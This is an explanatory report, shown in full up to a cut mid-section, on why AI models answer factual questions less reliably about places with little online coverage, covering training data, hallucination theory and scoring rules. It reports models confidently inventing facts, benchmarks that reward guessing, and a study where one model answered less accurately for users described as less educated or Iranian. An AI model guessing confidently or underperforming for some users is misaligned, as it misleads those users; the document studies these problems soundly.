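# Unequal factual reliability of AI models across places, and who bears the cost

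## What it means for accuracy to follow online coverage

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, give more accurate answers about some places than about others. Their accuracy tends to follow online coverage, meaning that answers about places with little text about them on the web are less reliable. Online coverage is the amount of text on the web about a place or thing, which can enter a model's training data or turn up in a search. Factual reliability means how often a system's factual statements are true, and how often it declines to answer when it lacks the information.

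Suppose someone asks a chatbot what year the general hospital in Toronto opened, then asks the same about the general hospital in Monywa, a city in central Myanmar. Many English-language pages give the Toronto date, while the Monywa date may appear in one or two documents, perhaps only in Burmese or only on paper. The chatbot will most likely give the right year for Toronto. It may also give the right year for Monywa, but it may instead give a wrong one just as fluently, which is a hallucination (a false statement that a model presents as fact). Or it may reply that it does not know, which researchers call abstention.

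A person who asks a model for a year can't tell a correct answer from a hallucinated one by looking at it. An abstention is less welcome than an answer, but it at least prompts the person to look elsewhere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gets 100 such questions about Canada and 100 about Myanmar, and answers 90 and 60 of them correctly. The difference in accuracy is 30 points whether the model gets the other 40 Myanmar questions wrong or abstains, but 40 false dates do far more damage than 40 abstentions. The reliability gap, meaning the difference in factual reliability between two places or populations on comparable questions, therefore has to account for both errors and abstentions.

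### Where a model's facts come from

A language model predicts text. Its developer trains it on an enormous collection of documents, the training data, which is split into tokens (words or pieces of words). Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. Nobody enters facts one by one. If many documents state when Toronto's hospital opened, the right year becomes the likely continuation of a sentence on the subject, and the model can later recall it from memory, without access to the documents. The model can also calculate a most probable year for the hospital in Monywa, whether or not any document ever gave one.

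Schwöbel, Golebiowski and colleagues (2023), in *Geographical Erasure in Language Generation*, showed how directly training text shapes a model's output. They gave several models the opening words "I live in" and computed the probability that each of 127 country names would come next. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gave Canada nine times the probability of Pakistan, although Pakistan has almost four times as many English speakers. The researchers then identified every country whose share of the world's English speakers was more than three times the probability it received. Nigeria, Pakistan, Eswatini, Uganda and Madagascar met this threshold under every model tested, and larger models did little better than small ones. The models' probabilities closely matched how often each country was named in the training text. These models are old, and the experiment measured how likely they were to name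 each country, not how often they answered questions incorrectly.

Most training text comes from the web, often through Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) lists C4 at 156 billion tokens and RefinedWeb at 600 billion, both derived from Common Crawl, compared with 4.3 billion for a Wikipedia release. Dataset builders discard much of the web before training. In *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs*, Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2025) selected pages in Portuguese, extracted the text and removed near-duplicates, which were about 40% of the remaining pages. They also tried two standard sets of quality rules, one of which discarded about 20% of documents and the other about 43%. A fact that appears on a single page reaches the model only if that page survives every step.

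A few places, such as Toronto, come up constantly in text. Very many others, known as the long tail, each appear rarely. These include Monywa and most villages in Canada.

Many chatbots can also use retrieval, which means they fetch documents, usually by web search, and answer from them. Kerche, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Web search in Latin America*, explain that the model turns the user's question into one or more searches, sends them to a conventional search engine, and writes a single answer from the ranked results. Retrieval can supply a date that the model didn't learn in training, but only if somebody has published it and the search engine ranks it high enough. Web sources are also unevenly distributed across places. Kerche and colleagues cite an estimate that the United States and Europe account for more than 78% of the world's domain registrations. Thin coverage can therefore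 make an answer less accurate whether the model relies on training or retrieval.

### The place, the asker and the language

The subject of the hospital question, the person asking it and the language it is asked in can each cause a gap in accuracy. Studies often don't separate these effects.

The amount of online text about a place most directly affects the accuracy of answers about that place. A Canadian and a Burmese user who ask about Monywa in the same English words both rely on the same scarce text.

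A user's location can affect a model's answer even when the wording of the question is identical, because the model may receive the location too. In *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, Col and Chan (2026) point out that companies that run chatbots often insert the user's location into the instructions that accompany a question. They tested five models with requests unrelated to geography, such as one for a metaphor about time, while naming one of 193 countries as the user's location. Llama 3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, mentioned the user's country in up to 31.7% of its replies, compared with 0.04% when it received no location. Col and Chan counted geographical references, not mistakes, so their results show that location can change an answer but not whether the change makes it more or less accurate.

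The evidence on accuracy is older and patchier. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) put short biographies of imaginary users before test questions. In a comparison of users from the United States and Iran, a Claude model of the time answered less accurately when the biography described someone with little education, and did worst when that person was Iranian. GPT-4 showed no significant difference by education. Both models are long out of date. A simpler effect can occur even when the model knows nothing about the user. People in Monywa ask about Monywa more often than people in Toronto do, so a model that is less accurate about Monywa will serve them worse even if it treats every user alike.

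Language is the remaining problem. Asking in a low-resource language, one with little digital text to train on, can lower the quality of an answer about Toronto as well as one about Monywa. Some of this effect appears even within English. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) made 190,911 variants of real users' requests at different levels of fluency and gave them to 34 open models. The quality of the replies differed substantially between the least and most fluent versions. But the requests were for help with writing, so the study does not show that models make more factual errors when users are less fluent.

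Language is a poor proxy for place, though datasets usually carry a language label and seldom a country label. For *AtlasNLP*, Nwatu, Amare and colleagues (2026) catalogued more than 13,000 records of language datasets from the research literature and looked for explicit evidence of the country each one represents. Among records with a known country, France, Switzerland and Canada account for about 63% of those in French, and Brazil and Portugal for about 69% of those in Portuguese. A good score in French is therefore weak evidence of a model's accuracy about Chad or Haiti.

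Kerche and colleagues took 1,901 news events in nine Latin American countries and varied the user's location and the query language separately. This gave them four kinds of user: a local, a member of the diaspora searching from abroad in the home language, a tourist searching within the country in a foreign language, and a foreigner elsewhere. A study that instead compares Burmese questions from Myanmar about Myanmar with English questions from Canada about Canada changes the language, the user's location and the country asked about all at once, so no analysis of its scores can identify which change lowered accuracy.

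### How unevenly the web covers the world

Wikipedia's coverage has been measured the longest, because many of its articles carry map coordinates. *Uneven Geographies of User-Generated Information* (Graham, Hogan and colleagues, 2014) used data from November 2012 on 44 language editions and found "simply not a lot of content" about much of the world. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *The Geographically Uneven Coverage of Wikipedia* (2014), Africa had 14% of the world's people but about 2.6% of the articles with coordinates, while Western and Central Europe had half of those articles. The institute also reported that Antarctica had 14,959, more than any African country.

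Newer counts give Africa a higher share. In 2025 an officer of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, said the continent accounted for around 10% of articles and 2% of editors, according to *African science and tech missing from Wikipedia*, a report by the news site SciDev.Net. Unlike the earlier count, the 10% figure is not restricted to articles with coordinates, so the difference between them does not show a fourfold rise. Automated programs can also inflate article counts, as they have in the Swedish and Cebuano editions, according to the Pew Research Center's *English is the most common language on Wikipedia*.

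The imbalance persists in current data about people. In *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata*, Kronk (2026) examined 6.5 million entries in August 2026 in Wikidata, the database of structured facts that accompanies Wikipedia. Western Europe and North America have 14% of the world's population but accounted for about 53% of the citizenship statements. Only 38% of the entries state a citizenship, so the true share could differ. Kronk also found that rural places made up 2.5% of classifiable birthplaces, against a global baseline of 27.4%, which suggests that coverage is uneven within countries as well as between them.

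In an appendix to *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) took a random sample of one billion tokens from DCLM, a web corpus that developers use to train models, and counted the names of ten large cities in each of several countries.

| Country | Mentions of its ten cities |
|---|---|
| Canada | 27,107 |
| China | 15,235 |
| India | 12,601 |
| Tunisia | 4,215 |
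| Pakistan | 3,627 |
| Myanmar | 761 |

Canada is mentioned about 36 times as often as Myanmar, which has more people, and more than twice as often as India, which has roughly 35 times Canada's population. Smaller differences are less reliable because some place names are ambiguous. Ziems and colleagues dropped names such as Hyderabad but kept Ariana, which is also a common first name, on the Tunisian list. This may well be why Tunisia has more mentions than Pakistan.

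Other researchers have studied where web pages come from rather than what they are about. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) traced a sample of 175,000 pages in C4 to the computers that host them. The United States hosted 51.3%. India hosted 3.4% as many pages as the United States, Pakistan 0.06% and Nigeria 0.03%, though all three have tens of millions of English speakers. Hosting is a rough guide to origin, because a Nigerian newspaper may well rent space in an American data centre. *Mapping Languages and Demographics with Georeferenced Corpora* (2020) used national web addresses, such as .ca for Canada, and found that sub-Saharan Africa had 2.6% of the web text and 10.1% of the population. That method excludes every .com site. Despite their different faults, both methods show that African countries supply far less text than their populations would suggest.

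Almeida and colleagues write that data originating in South America make up less than 0.2% of training datasets on average, a much-repeated figure that needs careful reading. It comes from Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024), *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, an audit of nearly 4,000 public datasets that recorded where the organisations behind each dataset had their headquarters. African and South American organisations accounted for less than 0.2% of the content, and North American and European ones for 93% of the text. But a dataset from California can describe Brazil at length, and the text part of the audit covers post-training datasets, which developers use to teach an already trained model to follow instructions and to prefer some replies over others. The 0.2% therefore measures who compiles such datasets, not how much of models' training data is about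 South America.

Population explains part of this geographic pattern. *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.52 between a country's population and how often its name appears in an extract of the Pile, another training corpus. Population accounts for about 27% (0.52 squared) of the variation in these counts, so most of the variation has other causes.

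Wealth is one of them. *Uneven Coverage of Natural Disasters in Wikipedia* (2020) compares coverage across countries for a single type of event, floods. English Wikipedia covered 47 of 69 floods (68%) in the richest group of countries and 9 of 46 (20%) in the poorest. Coverage in the groups in between ranged from 20% to 33% and did not rise steadily with income, so only the richest group had a clear advantage. George Mason University's *Dataset Maps* attributes 46% of the variation between countries in the Afrikaans part of a dataset built from Wikipedia to economic output, and 15.5% to population. Nwatu and colleagues likewise find the most research datasets for high-income countries, and none explicitly about 39 of the world's 197 countries.

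Connectivity also affects coverage, but only up to a point. In *What explains the worldwide patterns in user-generated geographical content?*, Graham (2014) reports that population, broadband access and the number of edits made from within a country together explain much of Wikipedia's coverage. Yet Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which are rich and well connected, had far fewer articles than the model predicted. Graham suspects that existing coverage encourages more coverage, because articles need published sources and editors find it easier to improve existing pages than to start writing about places with few or none. If so, better internet access alone will not fill the gaps.

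Online coverage also varies by language. Almeida and colleagues rank Portuguese as the fifth most spoken language in the world, yet it accounts for about 2% of the pages in Common Crawl, which *Quantifying Geospatial in the Common Crawl Corpus* (2024) describes as the largest free web crawl. People write mostly about what is near them, so the languages in a dataset affect which places it covers. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) shows this in the captions of image collections. English captions over-represent the United States, Britain and Canada, while Japan is the most common country in Japanese captions.

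Unequal online coverage of places does not by itself prove that models answer less accurately about some of them. How does scarce coverage of a fact lead to a wrong answer, and when does a model admit ignorance instead of guessing? How large are the gaps in accuracy between and within countries, how much of each is due to the place rather than the language, and does web search close them? What makes a comparison between two places fair, and what can a single average score hide? If some people get worse answers because of where they live, who bears the cost, and what do the developers who train these models and the deployers who offer them to the public owe those people?

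## How rare facts become wrong answers

Two studies from 2022 showed that a language model's accuracy when answering from memory depends on how often its training text mentions the subject of the question. The models they tested are long obsolete, but most later work builds on these studies.

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents relevant to each question in standard question sets. They treated a document as relevant to "In what city was the poet Dante born?" if it mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of trivia questions with about 10 relevant documents and more than 55% of those with about 10,000. The counts were rough. The researchers read a sample of 300 documents that their software had marked as relevant and found that 33%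 contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something useful.

Human annotators who had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that questions about obscure things are not inherently harder. Kandpal and colleagues also tested whether a lack of relevant documents causes wrong answers. They trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, then deleted every document relevant to a sample of questions, about 30% of the corpus, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that had lost many documents. The two models differed little on questions that had lost few, because the first had already got most of those wrong.

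The same study gives a reason to doubt that more web text would help. The researchers counted the documents relevant to each question in five text collections, including C4, the Pile and Wikipedia, and found that questions with few relevant documents in one collection usually had few in the others (rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97). A developer who adds another large scrape of the web will therefore mostly get more text about places that are already well covered, such as Toronto.

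Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used Wikipedia page views as a measure of popularity and put 14,000 questions to ten models. On the 4,000 least popular questions, a model with 6 billion parameters scored about 15% and a version of the far larger GPT-3 scored 19%. Larger models had improved mainly on popular subjects. Kandpal and colleagues did find gains on rare facts as models grew, but very slow ones. By their extrapolation, BLOOM would need more than 10^18 parameters to match people on such questions. (The paper's introduction gives a quadrillion, which is a thousand times fewer. Neither is a practical size.)

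Mallen and colleagues also noticed that models can guess some answers from the question alone. Accuracy on questions about which country something belongs to stayed high even for obscure subjects, because a name often reveals the country. A model may well place Monywa in Myanmar because the name looks Burmese, yet have no stored facts about its hospital. A test with many such questions will understate the reliability gap.

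The basic pattern still appears in recent work. *NanoKnow* (2026) sorted questions by how many training documents contained a verified answer, then tested nanochat, a small open model. The model was more than twice as accurate when the answer appeared in 51 or more documents as when it appeared in one to five.

### Facts that appear only once

These counts link scarce text to errors, but they don't explain why a model gives a wrong year instead of no year. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) offer a theorem as an explanation. It applies to base models, which have been trained on raw text but not yet trained to be assistants.

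The theorem covers arbitrary facts, which no pattern in the rest of the data would reveal. A birthday is an example, and the year a hospital opened comes close. The training data consist of N examples, each a question paired with either its correct answer or "I don't know". A question is a singleton if it appears with an answer exactly once. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N.

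The singleton rate is therefore a share of training examples, which can differ greatly from a share of distinct facts. *LMEnt* (2025) describes a training corpus that mentions 7.3 million entities (people, places and other named things). About 993,000 of them, or one in seven, have exactly one hyperlink pointing to them. Those links make up less than 1% of the corpus's 115 million links, because so many links point to a small number of famous entities.

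The idea behind the theorem goes back to Alan Turing. In any random sample, the share of draws that are things seen only once is a good estimate of the chance that the next draw will be something new. If 30% of the birthday statements in a sample are about people who appear only once, then about 30% of further birthday statements would be about people the sample missed. Training pushes a base model to imitate the text, so it too will state birthdays for people whose birthdays it never saw, and about as often. It has no basis for choosing among the 365 possible dates, so nearly all of those statements will be false.

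Kalai and colleagues turn this into a lower limit on the error rate, which holds with at least 99% probability:

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here err is the share of the model's responses that are false, and |E| is the number of wrong answers available for a question (the smallest such number, if questions differ). The term with N accounts for chance variation in the sample, and ln is the natural logarithm. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. Responses to which the model assigns a probability above 1/|E| make up some share of the training examples and some share of the model's own output, and δ is the difference between the two shares. Ordinary training on text tends to bring δ close to zero, because if a difference remains, a simple rescaling of the model's probabilities would improve its predictions.

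For birthdays, |E| is 364, so 2/|E| is 0.0055. These examples assume perfect calibration, so δ is zero. With a million training examples, the third term is (35 + 82.9)/1,000, or 0.118. A singleton rate of 30% then gives a floor of 0.300 − 0.0055 − 0.118 = 0.177, so the model must be wrong at least 17.7% of the time. With 100 million examples and a singleton rate of 2%, the deductions total 2.0 percentage points, which leaves no floor.

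This calculation depends heavily on the sample size, N. The next table keeps the singleton rate at 30% and changes only N. Its last column comes from the other half of the theorem, which shows that some calibrated model does at least as well as the figure given.

| Training examples | Every calibrated model errs at least | Some calibrated model errs at most |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | no floor | 34.0% |
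| 1 million | 17.7% | 31.2% |
| 10 million | 25.3% | 30.3% |
| 100 million | 28.0% | 30.0% |

The floor disappears at 100,000 examples because the proof becomes too loose to guarantee anything. Models trained on less data are not more accurate. The floor also drops when a question has few plausible answers, because a blind guess is often right. With only nine wrong options, the second term alone lowers it by 22 points.

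The direction of the effect in the two worked examples carries over to places, but the percentages do not, because Kalai and colleagues proved the theorem for a whole training set, not for regions within it. The examples can still illustrate how one method of training could guarantee errors about Myanmar, with a million statements and many singletons, but not about Canada, with 100 million statements and few singletons. However, a model can be well calibrated across everything it produces and badly calibrated on the small part that concerns Myanmar, in which case δ for that part is unknown. Applied country by country, the theorem also would not guarantee any errors about a country with only 100,000 statements, where errors should be more likely.

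The theorem still allows a finished chatbot to avoid hallucination. Kalai and colleagues note that a program never hallucinates if it answers from a fixed list and otherwise says it doesn't know. It avoids errors by giving up calibration in the theorem's sense. Later training can move a model towards this behaviour, but many of the scoring rules developers use reward guessing.

Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship by experiment in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before it, on sets of 10,000 film facts and varied the share of facts that appeared only once (the singleton rate). As the singleton rate rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose in a roughly straight line from about 0 to about 50%. The hallucination rate stayed below the singleton rate because miscalibration also rose, which the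 formula allows for.

Miao and Kearns then trained four small language models on invented biographies to test a remedy. Repeating 5% of the training examples ten times near the end of training cut hallucinations by about 40% in one model. Repetition helped less in others and worked only at a different stage of training. They see the result as a reason to question the routine removal of duplicates from training data. If three local sites carry the same notice about a hospital, removing duplicates leaves the fact in the training data once instead of three times.

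However, the 40% refers to what the model wrote unprompted. Repetition made it more likely to stick to facts it had learned well. When the researchers asked directly for a person's birthday, accuracy was about the same as before the repetition, while a model trained in the ordinary way kept slowly improving. Someone who asks about Monywa needs accurate answers to direct questions.

### Model size and frequency together

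The theorem leaves out model size, though larger models clearly recall more. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined size and frequency in one formula. They asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, ranging from broad (health) to narrow (biometric voter registration), and collected 8,913 references. SourceVerify, an automated service, compared each reference's title, authors, year, venue and identifier with scholarly databases, and a language model judged whether the reference was relevant to the topic. The researchers multiplied the two scores to get a quality score from 0 for an invented or irrelevant reference to 1 for a perfect one.

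Smith is a co-founder of SourceVerify. The other authors checked the service against human reviewers without using Smith's ratings. In 301 ratings, it accepted only references that the reviewers had judged to be real, but it failed to confirm 17 others they had judged real.

The formula is:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters. S is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, a catalogue of research, and stands in for how often the topic appears in training text. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 1, along an S-shaped curve that is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. The paper doesn't state the unit of P, but it must be billions. If P were the plain number of parameters, an 8-billion-parameter model would score almost exactly 1 on every topic, but Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.32.

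Smith and colleagues explain the shape of the formula in terms of signal and interference. A network represents each fact as a direction in a space. It has to hold far more facts than the space has dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles to one another, and many overlap slightly. When the model reads out one fact, it also picks up a little of every fact whose direction overlaps with it, which is the interference. The typical overlap between two directions shrinks with the square root of the number of dimensions, so a network with four times as many dimensions has half the overlap. Each further mention of a fact in training strengthens its signal. The model recalls a fact when its signal rises above the interference, so rare facts, which have weak signals, are the ones the model fails to recall first. The researchers present this as an account that fits their data, but don't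 claim to have ruled out others.

They fitted the formula to 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, using 3,661 of the references. Model size accounts for 42% of the variation in scores, and topic frequency for a further 18%. In the formula, having ten times as many works on a topic improves the score about as much as doubling the model's size.

In the paper's comparison, the most favourable case is climate change, with about 1.2 million works, and the least favourable is preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. The formula gives these scores for the two cases.

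| Parameters | Climate change | Rural school dropout prevention |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| 1,600 billion | 0.91 | 0.56 |

The gap more than doubles between the smallest size and the middle one, then shrinks by about a quarter. It is widest at roughly 210 billion parameters. Answers on the common topic start to improve while those on the rare topic are still near the bottom of the curve, and the rare topic catches up only after the common one has levelled off. A developer who replaces a small model with a medium-sized one can therefore improve the answers on both topics but widen the gap between them, and an average over the two would show only the improvement.

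The last row is less reliable, because it lies well beyond the 405 billion parameters of the largest model used in the fit. DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1,600 billion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change, almost as predicted, but only 0.43 on rural school dropout. Its gap was no narrower than the one the formula gives for 405 billion. This comparison is limited, because DeepSeek V4 Pro uses only some of its parameters for each token, unlike the models in the fit, and ten references on a single topic are a small sample. Still, the narrowing at large sizes is so far more a prediction of the formula than an observed result.

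Smith and colleagues estimate that it would take about 50 trillion parameters to raise the rare topic to 0.90. The published coefficients give about 33 trillion, and rounding could raise that only to about 35 trillion, so it doesn't explain the difference. Both estimates are more than 20 times the size of the largest model whose size the researchers knew.

The fabricated references suggest what happens below the threshold. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest model, gave nine references on political science, and eight were the same real book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years. Qwen3 8B named only 62 different first authors in 236 references, and cited an author called Smith in all 24 topics. Larger models more often started from a real paper and got some of its details wrong. If models get facts about places wrong in the same way, a weak model will give Monywa's hospital a year typical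 of hospitals in general, and a stronger one may give it the year of a better-documented hospital nearby, which is harder to spot.

There are good reasons not to apply the formula itself to places. Every topic and reference was in English, scholarly references are only one kind of fact, and S counts academic papers, not web pages about a town. The study is also correlational. Nobody varied how often a topic appeared in training while holding everything else fixed, as Kandpal and colleagues had done with a much smaller model. Smith and colleagues also acknowledge that S mixes how often the training text repeats a fact with how many facts there are. A model asked for references on climate change has over a million right answers available, while one asked about rural school dropout has very few. Part of the apparent effect of frequency may therefore be that questions with more right answers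 are easier to answer correctly. This problem would not arise for a hospital's opening year, which has only one right answer.

### Facts that a model stores but fails to recall

A model may answer wrongly because the fact is missing from its parameters, or because the fact is there but the question fails to bring it out. Smith and colleagues scored only the answers, so their data can't distinguish these two causes. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) designed a test that does distinguish them and ran it on 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, then among the strongest.

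They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia articles. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to that fact and asked it either to continue the sentence or to answer a question about what came next. They counted the fact as stored if the model was right more than half the time on either task. To test recall, they removed the article and asked four questions. Two followed the article's direction, such as where Oasis played its first show, and two reversed it, such as which band played its first show at the Boardwalk club. They counted the fact as recalled only if the model was right more than half the time on all four.

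The strongest models had stored 95 to 98% of the facts. But without thinking (generating intermediate text before the answer), they failed to recall between a quarter and a third. Some of the difference comes from the recall test being stricter. A fact counts as stored if the model succeeds on at least one of two tasks, but as recalled only if it succeeds on all four. The comparison between rare and popular facts is safer, because both kinds went through the same tests.

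Calderon and colleagues called facts rare if they came from the least-viewed fifth of the sampled articles and popular if they came from the most-viewed fifth. The results below are for Gemini 3 Pro. The recall figures cover only facts that the model had stored, and the figures with thinking are the rates without thinking plus the reported gains.

| Gemini 3 Pro | Popular facts | Rare facts | Gap in points |
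|---|---|---|---|
| Stored | 99.5% | 94.5% | 5.0 |
| Recalled without thinking | 84.6% | 63.3% | 21.3 |
| Recalled with thinking | 95.9% | 83.4% | 12.5 |

For these facts, most of the disadvantage of being rare comes from recall, which changes how older results should be interpreted. Kandpal and colleagues and Mallen and colleagues saw models fail on rare facts and inferred that the models had never learned them. That was probably mostly right for the models of 2022. But in Gemma 3, a family of small open models from Google, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while the share stored but not recalled grew, so failures of recall made up more of the larger models' errors.

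Without thinking, the model failed to recall 36.7% of the stored rare facts and 15.4% of the popular ones. With thinking, those rates fell to 16.6% and 4.1%. Thinking helped rare facts more, by 20.1 points against 11.3, and so narrowed the gap, but the ratio of the two failure rates rose from 2.4 to about four. A person who asks about rare things gets far fewer wrong answers than before, yet is at a greater relative disadvantage to someone who asks about popular things.

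Thinking can help a model answer even a question with no steps to work through, such as the year a hospital opened. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found two reasons. The first is the extra computation. They replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the words "Let me think" repeated to the same length, and accuracy on a set of difficult factual questions still rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. The second is that related facts help the model recall the answer. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal without thinking, the model gave a wrong name. With thinking, it listed the kings in order and reached the right one, Birendra. When the researchers turned thinking off and supplied the list of related facts without the answer, the model was right again.

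This second process can go wrong if the related facts are false. Gekhman and colleagues used web search to check the facts in the model's reasoning. On the same difficult questions, 41.4% of the answers were right when all the facts in the reasoning were true, and 26.4% when at least one was false. On a second, simpler set, the rates were 71.1% and 32.2%. These gaps overstate the harm because hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers. But a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared different attempts at the same question. The problem is likely to be worse for places with little online coverage, since related facts about them are usually rare too. For example, a model asked when Monywa's hospital opened has few well-documented hospitals nearby to start from.

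Thinking doesn't help every model. In the tests by Smith and colleagues, it raised Qwen3 8B's very low score but reduced Qwen3 14B's from 0.23 to 0.17 and Qwen3 32B's from 0.29 to 0.21. These are small models, and recalling a list of references is a different task from recalling a single fact. There is good evidence that thinking helps large models trained to think recall rare facts, but little evidence that it helps other models do so.

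### Places that Wikipedia barely covers

The finding of Calderon and colleagues is good news for a place like Monywa only if facts from Wikipedia can represent facts that Wikipedia lacks, and for the most part they can't. The rare facts in their study come from Wikipedia articles that few people read, but developers value Wikipedia as training text and are likely to include those articles. The researchers also used web search to filter their questions, and dropped any fact for which the search found more than one answer or the question proved unclear. This left only facts that somebody had written down clearly. Calderon and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for other kinds of text.

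Such a test could not have included the opening date of a provincial hospital if that date is recorded in one Burmese document or only on paper. It would also miss most facts about places without an article. Wikipedia covers Africa much more thinly than Europe, so a random sample of its facts leaves out a much larger share of what an African user might ask than of what a European user might. The 5-point gap in storage is between well-read and little-read articles, so it is weak evidence about the gap between places.

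Evidence from more obscure facts points to a larger storage problem. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) compiled 1,400 factual questions in seven levels of obscurity, many of them about institutions, landmarks and places. Across 93 open models of known size, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of parameter count. Newer models did no measurably better than older ones of the same size, even though they were much better at reasoning. Li's explanation is that a model can work out the answer to a reasoning problem but has to have stored a fact such as the year an institution was founded, and storage takes parameters. Some of the hardest questions were about computer scientists whose work had been cited only 10 to 50 times. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters couldn't reliably name such a person's field and one real piece of work.

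Li, like Smith and colleagues, scored only answers, so the model may have stored some of these facts and failed to recall them. Still, the strong dependence on size suggests that many were not stored, because size increased storage the most in the tests by Calderon and colleagues. The two studies are compatible if they cover different parts of the long tail, one covering little-read Wikipedia articles and the other covering people and institutions that hardly anyone writes about. Neither study measured where a given town falls between these groups. A district capital with a short Wikipedia article probably belongs in the first group, and its clinics and schools in the second.

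The remedy for a wrong answer depends on whether the model has stored the fact. If it has, a developer can improve the answer without new text, through better training or by letting the model think for longer. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that the strongest models had stored but not recalled directly, and at most a fifth of the facts they had not stored. For most facts it has not stored, a model without retrieval can only guess or abstain.

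## When a model guesses and when it says it does not know

A model that has stored nothing about Monywa's hospital can say it does not know a date instead of giving a false one. If it abstained whenever it was unsure, people asking about Monywa would get fewer answers than people asking about Toronto, but not necessarily more false ones. A base model won't abstain this way by default, but a finished chatbot may, depending on its further training and which tests its developer wants it to do well on.

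### How scoring rewards guessing

Most tests of language models award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. Kalai and colleagues found this grading in nine of the ten widely used tests they examined. Under it, an answer with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero, so any guess with some chance of being right beats abstaining. Developers compare and tune their models on such tests, and Kalai and colleagues argue that this is why finished chatbots still hallucinate.

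Their remedy is to charge for mistakes. The instructions for each question would state a confidence threshold, t. A right answer would earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer would cost t/(1 − t) points. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score is above zero only when p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper gives the penalty as 2, which doesn't match its formula.) An answer at 30% confidence then has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8, so the model scores better by abstaining. At 90% confidence the expected score is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, so answering is better.

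The two rules affect well-covered and thinly covered places differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gets 100 questions about Toronto and 100 about Monywa. It is 90% confident of its answers to 80 of the Toronto questions and 30 of the Monywa ones, and 30% confident of the rest. Its confidence is accurate, so answers at 90% confidence are right nine times in ten. If the model answers whenever the rule makes answering the better choice, the results are as follows.

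| Place | Cost of a wrong answer | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto | 0 | 78 | 22 | 0 |
| Monywa | 0 | 48 | 52 | 0 |
| Toronto | 3 points | 72 | 8 | 20 |
| Monywa | 3 points | 27 | 3 | 70 |

When there is no penalty for mistakes, the model gives 30 more false answers about Monywa than about Toronto. When each mistake loses 3 points, it gives five fewer false answers about Monywa than about Toronto. One in ten of its answers is then false for each city, so a user has equal reason to trust its answers about both. But it also gives 45 fewer correct answers about Monywa than about Toronto, compared with 30 fewer when there is no penalty.

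Guessing also gains more points where coverage is thin. Under the usual grading rule, it adds 21 right answers for Monywa and only 6 for Toronto. A test about obscure places would therefore reward guessing more under that rule than a test about famous ones.

Penalizing mistakes in training doesn't guarantee that a model will avoid guessing. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) used an equivalent rule to train Qwen3-14B, a small open model, by reinforcement learning, which makes higher-scoring responses more likely. They found no consistent gain, though the training was brief and ran on a single machine. They had more success on trivia questions with a selector, a separately trained copy of the model that released or withheld each answer. Compared with a filter based on the original model's own confidence, the selector raised the share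 of questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the share of those answers that were wrong from 23.0% to 14.5%.

### How often current models guess

At least one prominent test penalizes wrong answers. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), from Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, began with 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 point and an abstention earns 0. This is the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues with a confidence threshold of t = 0.5.

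Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate, which *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, defines as the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model got wrong, answered only partly or did not attempt.

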